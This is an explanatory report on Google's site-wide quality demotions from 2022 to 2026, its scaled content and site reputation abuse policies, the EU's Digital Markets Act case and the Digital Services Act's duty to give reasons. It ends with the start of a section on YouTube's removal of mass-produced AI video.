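In 2022 Google again targeted pages that read well enough but exist mainly to attract visits from search, as it had with Panda in 2011. As before, it relied mainly on demotion and judged whole sites. By 2024 it had also rewritten its spam rules for a web where anyone could produce thousands of such pages.

### A second site-wide score

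Google (2022) announced the helpful content system in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The system used a machine-learning classifier to identify content that had little value or was not particularly helpful to searchers. If a site had a relatively large amount of such content, its other pages could rank lower too. Sites with more of it were demoted more strongly, though a good page could still rank well if other signals favoured it.

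As with Panda, Google published questions for owners to ask themselves. They included whether the site had an audience that would come to it directly, whether the writers had used the product or visited the place, and whether the site used "extensive automation to produce content on many topics". Another asked whether the owner was writing to a word count because Google supposedly preferred one. (It doesn't, Google added.)

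Google advised site owners to remove unhelpful content, which was useful only if they could tell which pages the classifier rated unhelpful. Suppose it rates 400 of a site's 1,000 pages unhelpful, and the site's quality score is 1 minus half the unhelpful share, or 0.8. Deleting 300 of those 400 pages raises the score to 0.93. Deleting 300 pages at random removes about 180 good pages and leaves the score at about 0.8, because about 40% of the remaining pages are still unhelpful.

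The classifier ran continuously, so site owners did not have to wait for Google to rerun it, as they had with Penguin. But it lifted a demotion only once it detected that the unhelpful content had not returned "in the long-term", which could take months. Because the demotion was not a manual action, owners again got no notice and could not ask for reconsideration.

### September 2023 and March 2024

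The version of the helpful content system that caused the most complaints began on 14 September 2023 and took nearly two weeks to roll out. Google's status page for ranking updates gives the dates but doesn't describe what changed. It lists six updates launched between 22 August and 8 November that year, which made it hard for site owners to work out which one had affected them. A site that lost half its visitors in early October could have been affected by the helpful content system, a spam update that started on 4 October or a core update (a broad revision of the main ranking systems) that started the next day.

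In March 2024 Google absorbed the helpful content system into its main ranking systems. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explained that the company no longer used one signal or system to judge helpfulness. Its ranking systems worked mainly on individual pages, but also considered "some site-wide signals". The core update took 45 days, and a spam update ran during the first 15. Haynes (2024), a search consultant, concluded that owners who lost traffic in those two weeks could not tell which update was responsible. She also quoted a new Google help page that said large amounts of unhelpful content might still hold back a site's other pages, so the site-wide effect that the helpful content system introduced had apparently continued.

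### Scaled content abuse

On the same day, Google announced a rule against scaled content abuse, its term for generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. It replaced a rule on automatically generated content. Google's current examples include using AI tools to generate pages that add no value, stitching together text from other sites, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. A site that breaks the rule may rank lower or disappear from the results. (Google also introduced rules on expired domains and on site reputation abuse, in which outsiders place pages on a trusted site to profit from its ranking.)

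Google was targeting publishers like TS2 Space, a Polish satellite internet provider. According to The Decoder, it had published more than 300,000 AI-written blog posts in several languages since February 2023 and drawn millions of hits within a few months. At the one cent per page assumed earlier, the posts would have cost about $3,000.

The old rule depended on whether a machine had written the text, which Google said was no longer always clear. A publisher could have a language model write each article, pay somebody to change a few sentences, and then argue that a person had written it. The new rule removes that defence, and a useless page is no better for searchers if a person wrote it. The rule still allows honest uses of AI, such as the plumber's boiler-repair pages.

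The rule's weakness is that Google cannot observe a publisher's purpose. Almost every commercial site wants to rank well, and Google recommends search engine optimisation for content that serves readers. To judge whether ranking was the main aim, Google has to rely on traits such as the number of pages, their similarity and an odd range of subjects. A hotel-booking site and a spam site may both have 5,000 nearly identical pages about towns.

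Even site owners may be unsure whether they are writing for readers or for search engines. Search Engine Roundtable quotes a creator who lost 98% of her traffic, attended a Google event, and left "realizing I was still writing for Google and not my readers", though she had thought she was doing the right thing. She said Google admitted that it had unintentionally encouraged long, keyword-heavy articles over the years.

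The other half of the definition, "little to no value to users", is easier to apply, though reviewers can still disagree. They can check whether a page answers the question in its title or contains anything that other pages do not. Google says in *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* that it cannot identify unhelpful pages from their content alone, because a poor page can contain all the right words. It looks for manipulative behaviour instead and keeps its techniques secret.

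### What the 45% measured

In *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), Google predicted that its March update and earlier work would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. After the rollout, it raised the figure to 45%. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the changes addressed low-quality AI content designed to attract clicks, but Google did not say how much of the reduction was AI text.

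The 45% figure covers all changes since 2022, so the March update accounts for only part of it. Suppose there were 100 low-quality results in 2022 and earlier changes had already removed 30. The March update would then have cut the remaining 70 to 55, a 21% reduction. Google also did not disclose how common low-quality results were in 2022. If they made up 10% of results then, they still made up 5.5% in April 2024, but if they made up 1%, the April figure was only 0.55%. Google spoke of keeping such content at "very low levels" in its announcement, which would mean the 45% reduction was from a low starting level.

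Google attributed the forecast to "our evaluations" without defining low quality or describing the sample. Haynes suspects the forecast came from the scores that Google's paid quality raters give to search results. If so, Google judged the change by much the same measure it uses to develop its rankings, and those scores could have improved more than searchers' experience did.

### A year of product searches

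The best independent evidence on how long such updates help just predates these changes. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They built 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from the categories in two public product lists. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to 19 September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes searches on to Google. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the year.

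The researchers counted affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader buys something. They appeared on 29% of the pages from Google and around 41% of those from Bing and DuckDuckGo. The share was 18% for a simple research search engine without commercial ranking signals, and 2.35% in a large archive of popular web pages. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive text.

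Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's updates had a noticeable but "mostly short-lived" effect on spam. Some spam sites vanished within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped after September 2022 and again after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained their positions. Still, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start.

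The largest drop came between the first and second collections, but Google released both its first helpful content update and a separate product reviews update in that period, so the study can't separate their effects. It also had no control group of searches unaffected by the updates. Bing's most link-heavy pages had almost 70% fewer affiliate links in August 2023 than in February, and the researchers could not tell whether Bing had cracked down or had only benefited from Google's updates.

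The researchers' measures of quality are indirect. One is the presence of affiliate links, which many good reviews also carry. Another is the average ratio of distinct words to total words. It fell in the results of all three search engines, which the researchers take as a sign of declining text quality, but it also tends to fall as pages get longer. When two of the researchers sorted the most common sites by hand, they agreed on 76% of them. They disagreed mostly about whether a site was a magazine, a review farm or spam, a distinction Google has to make for the whole web.

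The study last collected data five days into the September 2023 rollout, too early to measure the effects of that update or the March 2024 changes. Nobody appears to have repeated it since. In the closest work, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Only about a third of the pages returned for a query in one wave appeared again in the next. Yet the websites' average quality score rose by just 1%, from 0.782 to 0.792, while Google completed three core updates and two spam updates.

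That small rise is consistent with Google's 45% figure. Suppose 3% of results came from sites with a score of 0.2 and Google replaced 45% of them with results from sites that scored 0.8. The average would rise by only 0.008, or about 1%. Robertson and colleagues also scored whole websites instead of individual pages, and they took their queries from social media posts that urged people to search for something, often a conspiracy theory, so their data provide little evidence about searches for headphones.

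### HouseFresh

HouseFresh reviews air purifiers. Nieman Lab describes it as an independent site without advertisements that buys the machines with its own money, tests them with incense sticks and earns commissions from affiliate links. Those links would have made its pages look like part of the problem by the count that Bevendorff and colleagues used.

In February 2024, HouseFresh (2024) warned readers not to trust the product recommendations of well-known newspapers and magazines that ranked first in Google's results. Bevendorff and colleagues had also observed that magazines seemed to be the most common type of site among newcomers to the top 30, which suggested to them that adding a low-quality review section to a respectable site was good business.

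Two reports say HouseFresh lost over 90% of its Google traffic, but they attribute the loss to different updates. PPC Land reports a 95% drop, from 4,000 visitors a day to about 200, after the September 2023 update. Search Engine Land's *Small review site lost 91% of its Google traffic* (2024) dates the loss to the March 2024 core update.

By October 2025, HouseFresh's visibility in search was higher than before the drop. Gisele Navarro, its managing editor, credited "hard work and a lot of luck" and could not name a change to the site that explained the recovery. She and her one colleague had improved the design and the articles, built a popular YouTube channel and worked with Linus Tech Tips, a much larger channel, which led more people to search for HouseFresh by name. She also thought Google's later updates and its action against rented-out sections of big sites had helped.

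Other publishers fared worse. Test Coches, a Spanish car site that says people write all its articles, lost three million monthly readers. The British gaming site GGRecon closed. An Australian lifestyle publication spent $200,000 trying to recover but still fell from eight million monthly visitors to 300,000.

### Twenty publishers at Google

On 29 October 2024, Google invited 20 independent publishers to its headquarters to discuss their losses. Danny Sullivan, who handled Google's public communication about search, had already told Search Engine Roundtable that some of the smaller sites were "really good sites" (*My Interview Of Google's Search Liaison On The August 2024 Core Update*, 2024). No press attended the meeting, so the quotations from it come from the publishers' own notes. Search Engine Roundtable (2024) collected them with a warning that they were second-hand.

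Several attendees wrote that Sullivan apologised and assured them there was nothing wrong with their sites. One recalled him saying that her site's problem lay with Google. Pandu Nayak, Google's chief scientist for search, reportedly said he was "very very sorry" but could not promise that anyone would recover. Sullivan added that the results page had changed so much that traffic would not return to its September 2023 level. He also said that some sites that blamed the update had only slipped from first place to second or third.

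According to one attendee, Nayak also insisted that Google demotes only individual pages and has no site-wide classifier. That is hard to reconcile with the site-wide signals in Google's March post, or with the experience of people whose whole sites had dropped in the rankings overnight. He may have made a weaker claim, since PPC Land reports him saying that Google determines rankings *primarily* at page level.

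More than a year after the update, Google had looked at 20 demoted sites and conceded that its systems had misjudged them. But Sullivan had picked those 20 from over 13,000 submissions, looking for legitimate cases and thoughtful feedback, and he told the owners that Google would not have invited them if something had been wrong with their sites. Because the sites were chosen for being good, we can't use them to estimate how many of the remaining submissions came from wrongly demoted sites. The number could have been 20 or 10,000. The submissions also leave out owners who never complained, including those who had already given up.

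Moz, a marketing-software company, compared larger groups of sites and found that those hit by the helpful content updates averaged 37 on its own measure of brand strength, against 50 to 52 for other sites, according to PPC Land. This gap is consistent with both the complaint that Google favours famous names and a well-aimed crackdown, since content farms seldom have strong brands. Only blind ratings of randomly chosen sites could distinguish between these explanations.

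### How many recovered?

Nobody has counted how many sites recovered. PPC Land reports that analysts knew of no recoveries before the core update of August 2024, almost a year after the losses. Some of the sites that improved with that update fell again in December. More recovered with the June 2025 core update. Niche Site Growth, a newsletter, describes one affiliate blog that had been down by more than 90% for over a year and then reached new highs. The blog published buying guides, and the newsletter believes the 2023 update hit that type of site hardest. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, says its own recovery took more than two years and came after it had cut staff. In October 2025, Navarro was still looking for sites that had rebounded as strongly as hers.

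These cases show that recovery was possible but not how likely it was, because comebacks attract attention and sites that closed in 2024 have nobody left to report on them. Two attendees of the October meeting have since complained that Google failed to act on the feedback it received (PPC Land covers their accounts), though they speak only for themselves.

Falling search traffic also makes recoveries harder to recognise. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites Chartbeat data showing that page views from Google Search fell by 34% across thousands of sites between December 2024 and December 2025. A site that kept all its rankings but followed this average would have gone from 4,000 such views a day to 2,640. Its owner could easily mistake that drop for a penalty, and an owner whose rankings had fully recovered might see too few visitors to believe they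 had.

### Four spam updates in 2026

Google released four spam updates in 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*).

| Update | Start | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| March | 24 March | 19.5 hours |
| June | 24 June | 2 days |
| August | 18 August | about 3 days |
| September | 24 September | nearly 14 days |

Google disclosed very little about any of these updates. It called the March, June and September releases "a normal spam update" that applied to all languages and countries. According to PPC Land (2026), Google released the August update without a list of targets, a blog post or a new rule. Google has not said that the update targeted AI text. A year earlier, Google declined to tell Search Engine Roundtable (2025) what share of searches the August 2025 update affected, though it had published that figure for Penguin in 2012.

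*Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by the consultancy GSQi, describes four unnamed sites that lost rankings in August. The first covered a subject that can affect people's health or money, and used templates to build pages for many countries, with AI text in between. It lost its rankings for more than 200,000 queries. The second had copied its product lists from Amazon and added long passages that a detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. The third had 1.5 million pages, about 85% of them built from templates, but it also had some apparently genuine contributions from users. The fourth redirected visitors to even riskier sites.

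All four sites sound like fair targets, but we can't tell from them what Google was aiming at. Glenn Gabe, who wrote the case studies, sells help with recovery and found the sites through his own research or because their owners contacted him. The two sites on which he identified AI text also used templates on a huge scale, so Google might have demoted them for that alone. Comparing sites built from similar templates, with and without AI text, would be more informative.

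General impressions are even less reliable. Search Engine Land's *Google June 2026 spam update done rolling out* (2026) said the June update felt a bit bigger than March's. Safari Digital, a marketing agency, found June far milder than an "extremely volatile" March. But after the August update, it called March "quite a mild spam update" and reported little change across the more than 100 websites it tracks. Search Engine Land also said that every spam update hits some sites that do not spam, but nobody has estimated how many.

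### Spam for AI answers

In May 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. A language model writes these answers by summarising pages that the system retrieves, so a publisher can profit from a page that nobody visits. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that produces material to manipulate AI answers, says they offer a route "that needs no reader at all", whereas traditional search spam still has to persuade human readers, often by making one source look like many.

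Rare questions are probably the easiest to manipulate. Suppose only four honest pages discuss which brand of pool heater lasts longest, and the system reads ten pages before it answers. A seller who puts up six sites, each with one article praising his brand, supplies the majority. At $10 per domain and one cent per article, he pays $60.06. The sites don't need to outrank a well-known competitor as long as the system reads them.

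The scaled content rule already covered some of this, since one of its examples is creating several sites to hide the scale of an operation. The new definition also covers people who don't care about their position in the list of links. But purpose is still hard to judge. A manufacturer that publishes clear specifications so that an AI system will quote them is also trying to influence the answer, and Google has to decide when that becomes manipulation.

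The rule applies only to AI responses in Google Search, but it may indirectly benefit other companies' chatbots. According to Gabe, ChatGPT sometimes draws on Google's results, so a site that Google demotes may also disappear from ChatGPT's answers. He believes that efforts to influence AI answers have led to a surge in scaled content and explain why Google released so many spam updates in 2026. Google has not confirmed this.

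### Measuring gets harder

Outsiders are also losing some of their ability to check how Google's updates affect sites. According to trade-press reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026), Google has served altered results to suspected rank trackers since September 2026, replacing some sites with forums and social networks. One tracking firm found altered results on 8% of its pages, and another, Ahrefs, put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. Errors of that size could easily hide an update's effect on a small site or be mistaken for one.

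Google's spam rules forbid automated queries without permission, including those that check rankings. Google has a legitimate interest in stopping these queries, since they use up its resources and help spammers test what works. But Bevendorff et al. and Robertson et al. also collected their results automatically. Anyone who wants to repeat their work now has to find out whether Google shows their software the same results it shows people, or get Google's permission for the study.

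Google followed the spam updates with a core update in November. Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, compares it to the 2011 crackdown and advises site owners to check which of their template-built sections lost visibility. Gabe (2026), in *Twas The Core Before Core*, relied on traffic data from site owners because the tracking tools had become too erratic. Google then announced the December core update in advance. Gabe suspects it did so because of new requirements from Britain's competition authority, which take effect in mid-December and oblige Google to notify UK site owners of significant ranking changes and let them submit feedback.

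## Europe's challenge to Google's site reputation policy, and the duty to give reasons

Publishers in the European Union objected to Google's site reputation abuse policy, another of the spam rules it announced in March 2024. Their complaints led to an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the conduct of very large platforms. In August 2026 Google stopped applying the rule's main penalty to searches made in Europe.

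### Renting a newspaper's reputation

Site reputation abuse, which search marketers call parasite SEO, exploits a trusted site's ranking. For example, a coupon company might pay a newspaper a fee or a share of its sales commissions to host the company's discount codes in a section of the newspaper's site.

The arrangement works because Google rates sites as well as pages. *Annex 1* (2026), which the company sent to Britain's competition authority to defend the rule, explains that the same content will rank higher on a site with a better reputation, all else being equal. Under the formula from the Panda example, *r* × *q*, a good coupon page (*r* = 80) on an independent site with a modest reputation (*q* = 0.6) would score 48. A weaker coupon page (*r* = 70) on a newspaper's site with *q* = 0.9 would score 63 and rank above it.

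The annex describes a quality signal that Google applies to every page of a site. This is hard to reconcile with Pandu Nayak's reported claim in October 2024 that Google had no site-wide classifier.

With scaled content abuse, Google has to guess whether a publisher's main aim was to rank. With site reputation abuse, some of the sellers have explained their aim openly. The annex quotes a co-founder of The Savings Group, which runs coupon sections for publishers, as saying in 2023 that it helped them "generate passive income by essentially leveraging the domain authority they already had".

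The evidence of harm to searchers is thinner. Google says it received over 1,000 user complaints about the practice before it introduced the rule, which is few for a service of its size. It also quotes the founder of Coupons4u, an independent coupon site, who found it "pretty much impossible" to build such a business while competing with newspapers' domains. He had an obvious interest, but he was also the kind of competitor the practice would hurt. Google doesn't estimate how many search results came from rented sections, or how much worse they were than the pages they displaced.

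### The rule gets stricter

Google gave sites two months to prepare and began enforcing the rule on 6 May 2024 through manual actions, which required a human reviewer to judge each case. According to PPC Land (2026), the early penalties fell mostly on coupon partnerships and sponsored content. Forbes removed its coupon directory that month. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) dates enforcement in Europe to January 2025.

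A manual action demoted only the third-party section, so the newspaper's own articles kept their rankings. That made it much more precise than Panda's site-wide score. Google also notified owners, who could ask for reconsideration, as with any manual action.

At first, a publisher could claim an exception if it supervised its sponsored section. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) ended that exception in November. Google had reviewed licensing agreements, part-ownership and white-label services (which a partner runs under the publisher's brand), and concluded that "no amount of first-party involvement" changed the third-party nature of the content. Reviewers would not simply accept a site's own account of how it produced the pages.

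This closed a loophole, since a newspaper could have assigned an editor to glance at the coupons once a week. But it also meant real editorial work no longer counted in a publisher's favour. Google's definition of third-party content included anything by people the site did not employ directly, such as freelancers. Google added that freelance work broke the rule only if the site was also trying to exploit its ranking, so the outcome again depended on the site's purpose.

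A publisher also could not avoid the policy by moving the section to a subdomain, as HubPages had done in 2011 with some encouragement from Google. Google warned that it might treat a move within the same domain as an attempt to get around the rule and take broader action against the site. Moving the content to a new domain with no reputation was usually acceptable, because the content would no longer benefit from the old site's reputation.

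### An ordinary partnership or a bought ranking?

Publishers argued that Google was penalising a normal way to fund journalism. Sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income for news organisations, and a manual action could remove either from search almost overnight, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*.

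*Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) relays the most detailed complaints, which come from Richard Reeves of the Association of Online Publishers. Reeves said that one publisher dropped its coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the policy and took all the work in-house. It still received a manual action, and its voucher traffic never recovered. He also said that publishers could not tell whether Google was tracking their ratio of freelancers to staff, or how long they would have to maintain a particular one to satisfy Google.

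If Reeves's account of the coupon publisher is accurate, Google penalised first-party content under a rule against third-party content. But the publisher is anonymous, and Google's reviewers may have had grounds to doubt that the suppliers had gone. Outsiders can't tell whether Google or the publisher was right without seeing the reviewers' reasons.

Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the complainants, alleged a commercial motive, saying Google had launched its own coupon services directly after penalising its rivals. That timing would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show that the penalties were wrong. Independent coupon sites, which were also rivals, kept their rankings, and Britain's competition authority noted that the policy had not affected them. Google cites this as evidence that it treats all coupon content alike and acts only when somebody has bought a better position.

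Google also cites HouseFresh, an air purifier review site, as a success story. According to the annex, the site's traffic recovered when Google began enforcing the rule. HouseFresh's managing editor gave the rule only part of the credit, and the site changed so much else in the same period that this one recovery can't show what the rule achieved.

Publishers and Google could both have produced better evidence. The rule permits third-party content that a publisher promotes directly to its readers, so the sources of a section's traffic are relevant. A section that gets 60% of its visitors from the newspaper's own pages probably serves the newspaper's readers, but if 98% come from search, the newspaper is mainly supplying its reputation to help the content rank. Publishers have these figures for their own sites. Google could have reported how many manual actions it took under the rule and how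 many it reversed on reconsideration.

### The Digital Markets Act case

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Article 6(12) requires them to give businesses access to their search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In April 2025, several European media associations asked the European Commission to act against Google's policy under the DMA. They complained of "non-transparent manual penalty adjustments" and inconsistent enforcement, according to MLex's *Google's 'site reputation abuse' policy infringes EU's DMA, publishers say* (2025). The German media company ActMeraki had also filed a complaint.

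The European Commission opened proceedings against Google on 13 November 2025. Its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) gives the grounds: Google demotes parts of publishers' websites that contain content from commercial partners, which may affect "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money. The Commission aimed to finish within 12 months and could impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*, an account of the announcement by CDE Almería, a university documentation centre. Opening the case did not mean the Commission had found a breach.

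The Commission asked whether Google's conditions were fair to businesses, while Google repeatedly answered that the policy improved search results. The policy could have improved results and still broken the law. For example, if a policy removes 1,000 misleading casino pages and 100 honest coupon sections, the average searcher may be better off, but the owners of the coupon sections would still have a good claim that Google had treated them unfairly.

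The content strategist Lars Lofgren argued that the Commission was protecting big publishers' spam revenue while ignoring the thousands of independent sites that had lost their traffic because of Google's ranking changes, PPC Land reports. HouseFresh and the other small sites from the previous section had no comparable case before the Commission. Ranking systems had demoted them, and such demotions are harder to challenge than a named penalty with a date.

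In May 2026, Google offered to adjust how it applied the policy to news sites and to make its effects on them more transparent, according to The Next Web (2026). Google did not publish the full terms. When a reporter asked for them, the company replied only that it was engaging constructively with the Commission, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) recounts. (The €460 million fine over Google Search that the Commission imposed in July was for favouring Google's own services, a separate case that Rijo (2026) covers in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.)

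### What changed on 30 August 2026

Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on 28 August, gave site owners two days' notice of the change. Since 30 August, manual actions under this policy have had no effect on results for people searching in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google also promised to lift existing manual actions there. This applies wherever the website is based, so a French newspaper's casino section can rank far down the results in London but normally in Paris. According to Search Engine Roundtable, this is the first time Google has varied the outcome of a spam policy by the searcher's location.

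Searchers in the EEA don't necessarily see these sections where they ranked before the penalties. Google may instead separate a section from its host, so that it gradually comes to rank by its own reputation. Continuing the coupon example, suppose that the hosted section would deserve only *q* = 0.5 by itself, and that a manual action cuts a page's score by 80%:

| Page and treatment | Calculation | Score |
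|---|---|---|
| Independent coupon site | 80 × 0.6 | 48 |
| Hosted page with the newspaper's full reputation | 70 × 0.9 | 63 |
| Hosted page halfway through separation | 70 × 0.7 | 49 |
| Hosted page after full separation | 70 × 0.5 | 35 |
| Hosted page under a manual action | 63 × 0.2 | 12.6 |

Once separation is complete, the independent site ranks first, as it would under a manual action. But the hosted page can climb again by improving, whereas under a manual action even a perfect page (*r* = 100) would score only 18. Separation fits Google's stated aim of ranking pages on their merits better than manual actions did. Its weakness is that it happens gradually. The hosted page is still ahead halfway through, and Google hasn't said whether the process takes weeks or years. A coupon company that can move to another newspaper before separation is complete may never lose the benefit.

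Google had described similar systems in November 2024, when it said it could treat a section as a standalone site if it was starkly different from the rest of the site. Google said this was not a demotion and did not mean the site had broken a rule.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed the change as "the repeal of this policy", according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. That description overstates the change, since Google still reviews sites under the policy and can remove the ranking advantage those sites were selling. Regnier added that the Commission would monitor whether the new approach complied with the DMA. Neither he nor Google announced that the case was closed.

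Reuters reported that the policy would not change outside the EEA, but Google rewrote part of it worldwide. Google now tells reviewers to determine whether a section has had "sufficient input, editorial oversight, or contribution from the host site". Under the November 2024 version, no amount of such involvement could excuse a section that existed to exploit the host's ranking. Publishers outside the EEA can still receive a manual action, but they have regained much of their ability to defend a section by pointing to their involvement in it.

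Reviewers consider four things: whether the section looks like the rest of the site, whether its quality is noticeably lower, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same content appears on other sites. No single factor is decisive. Google gives three examples. It would probably leave alone a newspaper's coupon section if a partner supplied the codes but the newspaper selected and organised them, linked to them from its homepage and handled complaints. It would probably accept a freelancer's cooking articles with affiliate links. Outside the EEA, it would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils on a business site if the article copied a marketplace's text and readers could not reach it from the homepage.

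### Is separation easier to contest?

On paper, publishers have gained several rights. Google says it will notify them when a review leads to separation. They can ask for reconsideration, and websites in the EEA will get an answer "within a short timeframe" with more detailed reasons. Eligible sites that still disagree can go to mediation. Article 6(12) requires gatekeepers to provide an alternative way of settling disputes, so Google did not offer mediation purely by choice.

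Mediation's usefulness depends on details missing from the announcement. PPC Land points out that the announcement doesn't name a mediator, define an eligible site or specify what a successful mediation would oblige Google to do. Mediation normally needs both parties' agreement, so Google might be able to refuse any settlement it dislikes.

Separation is also harder to prove. A manual action has a date, and when Google lifts it the owner can see whether the rankings return. Separation works gradually, alongside other ranking changes. Suppose a coupon section loses 40% of its search traffic over six months in which Google releases two core updates. Its owner can show the loss, but only Google can tell how much of it came from separation. And if Google's automatic systems separate a section without human review, Google does not promise in its documentation to notify the owner, who may not know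 there is anything to contest.

Nobody appears to have measured what the change did to European search results. Google's spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that European users were no less frustrated by parasite SEO than others, which may be true but doesn't measure the change's effect. The split between regions offers a good way to do that. Researchers could list sections that had manual actions in August and compare their positions in, say, Ireland and Britain before and after the 30th. The effects of a worldwide spam update would largely cancel out because it would affect both countries. But in September Google rolled out other changes to EU results to comply with the DMA, which would not cancel out, and began serving altered results to suspected rank trackers. A study would need data from the first days of September or from real users.

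### Reasons for restrictions under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law, requires a service that stores users' content to send them a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, cuts off income from it or suspends their account. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule the platform applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal.

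The duty to explain demotions matters because users often can't detect them. A creator will notice if a video disappears, but may blame the video itself if views fall from 10,000 to 1,000. In the law article *Great Disappearance Acts*, Friedmann (2026) calls this shadow banning and criticises platforms for suppressing posts without any procedure that would make the suppression visible. In Europe, the DSA would entitle the Facebook Pages and YouTube channels from earlier sections to an explanation.

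The duty to give reasons does not apply when platforms restrict deceptive, high-volume commercial content. It would make little sense to require an explanation for someone who runs 10,000 fake accounts. But a platform that mistakes an honest seller for a spammer may also conclude that it owes the seller no explanation, so people wrongly flagged by a spam classifier could be the least likely to find out why.

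A user who disagrees has at least six months to complain to the platform, which may not leave the decision on the complaint entirely to automated systems. The user can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body, free or for a nominal fee, though the body's decision does not bind the platform. These two rights apply to "online platforms", a category that includes YouTube but not Google Search, which the law classes as a search engine. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* limits out-of-court settlement in the same way. Even the duty to give reasons is hard to apply to search, since Google indexes pages that other companies store. The owner of a demoted website therefore has to rely mainly on what Google offers under the DMA.

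Success rates from settlement bodies can be misleading because they may include cases users won by default. Suppose a body decides 1,000 disputes. In 600 of them the platform never sends the disputed post, so the body rules for the user by default. It examines the post in the other 400 and finds for the user in 120. The body could report that users won 72% of cases, although they won only 30% of the cases it examined. Neither percentage describes the platform's decisions as a whole, because users choose which disputes to bring. The body's rulings are also not binding, so a win doesn't necessarily restore the post.

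Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. Outsiders can use it to count restrictions by platform, type and stated ground, and to see how often platforms report using automation. They can't use it to calculate what share of the restrictions were correct, because the entries don't include the posts. If two platforms each reported a million demotions for spam, and 1% were wrong on one platform and 50% on the other, their entries could look the same.

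The database's counts also depend on what platforms choose to call a demotion. Feeds and search engines rank everything, so a low position isn't necessarily a demotion. If a platform subtracts points from a post for breaking a rule, it clearly owes the post's author a reason. If it instead trains its ranking system to give such posts fewer points, it can argue that it has only ranked them. Google makes a similar argument when it distinguishes between demoting a section of a site and measuring that section separately. A low number of reported demotions could therefore mean that a platform rarely demotes posts, or that its ranking system lowers them in ways the platform doesn't report as demotions.

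### Would explanations help spammers?

Google has kept its ranking signals secret since Panda so that spammers can't tailor pages to them. The worry is reasonable, given the model of strategic classification in the section on link spam. EU lawmakers accepted the point in a 2019 regulation on how platforms treat businesses. Google quotes the preamble, where they wrote that transparency should not impair a search engine's ability to act against "bad faith manipulation".

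Individual explanations can also reveal information to spammers. Suppose a spammer submits 100 versions of a page that each differ in one trait. He learns which versions pass even if the platform only accepts or rejects them, but if it also explains each rejection, he learns why the others failed and needs fewer attempts. Secrecy slows him down but doesn't stop him, as TastyPlacement's $40 experiment with links showed. It also hurts honest owners more than spammers, because a spammer can sacrifice 100 cheap domains to learn what the classifier rejects, while a newspaper has only one domain to lose.

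One reply is that Google could disclose the rule and the decision but not the signals. It could tell a newspaper that it separated the coupon section because most of its text appears on 40 other sites and no editor takes responsibility for it. The newspaper could then correct Google's facts or fix the section. Google wouldn't have to reveal how it found the section, how it measures similarity or how many copies it tolerates.

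The risk also depends on how hard a trait is to fake. Under Google's new test, a coupon company can copy a newspaper's fonts and add an editor's name in an afternoon. Writing different text for every newspaper used to be harder. A company that serves 50 newspapers and lists 2,000 shops on each needs 100,000 descriptions, which would cost $1.5 million at $15 each but only $1,000 if an AI system wrote them at one cent each. The duplication test therefore now excludes very few companies that know about it. But handling readers' complaints about expired codes takes continuing work. If Google's disclosure persuades coupon companies to do that work, searchers benefit even if the companies only want to keep their rankings.

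Another reply is to let auditors see what the public can't. The DSA already requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year, and lets approved researchers request internal data to study certain broad risks to society. An auditor could draw 400 penalties at random and have trained reviewers judge them again without seeing the original verdicts. If 40 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take about three percentage points. Publishing that figure wouldn't help spammers evade detection. It would also cover people who never appealed, if the auditor sampled from all penalties, including demotions that the platform treats as ordinary ranking.

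## YouTube's removal of mass-produced AI video, 2025–2026

In 2017 YouTube withdrew advertising from individual videos that advertisers disliked. By 2025 it also had to deal with channels that used AI to make hundreds of nearly identical videos, where the problem was less any single video than the repetition. It relied on two existing policies, its rule on which channels may earn money and its spam policy, which lets it close a channel.

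### "Inauthentic" mostly means repetitive

On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and made explicit that it covered mass-produced videos. It called this a minor update, since such videos had never qualified for a share of advertising income. A member of YouTube's support team said viewers often consider them spam, according to PPC Land.

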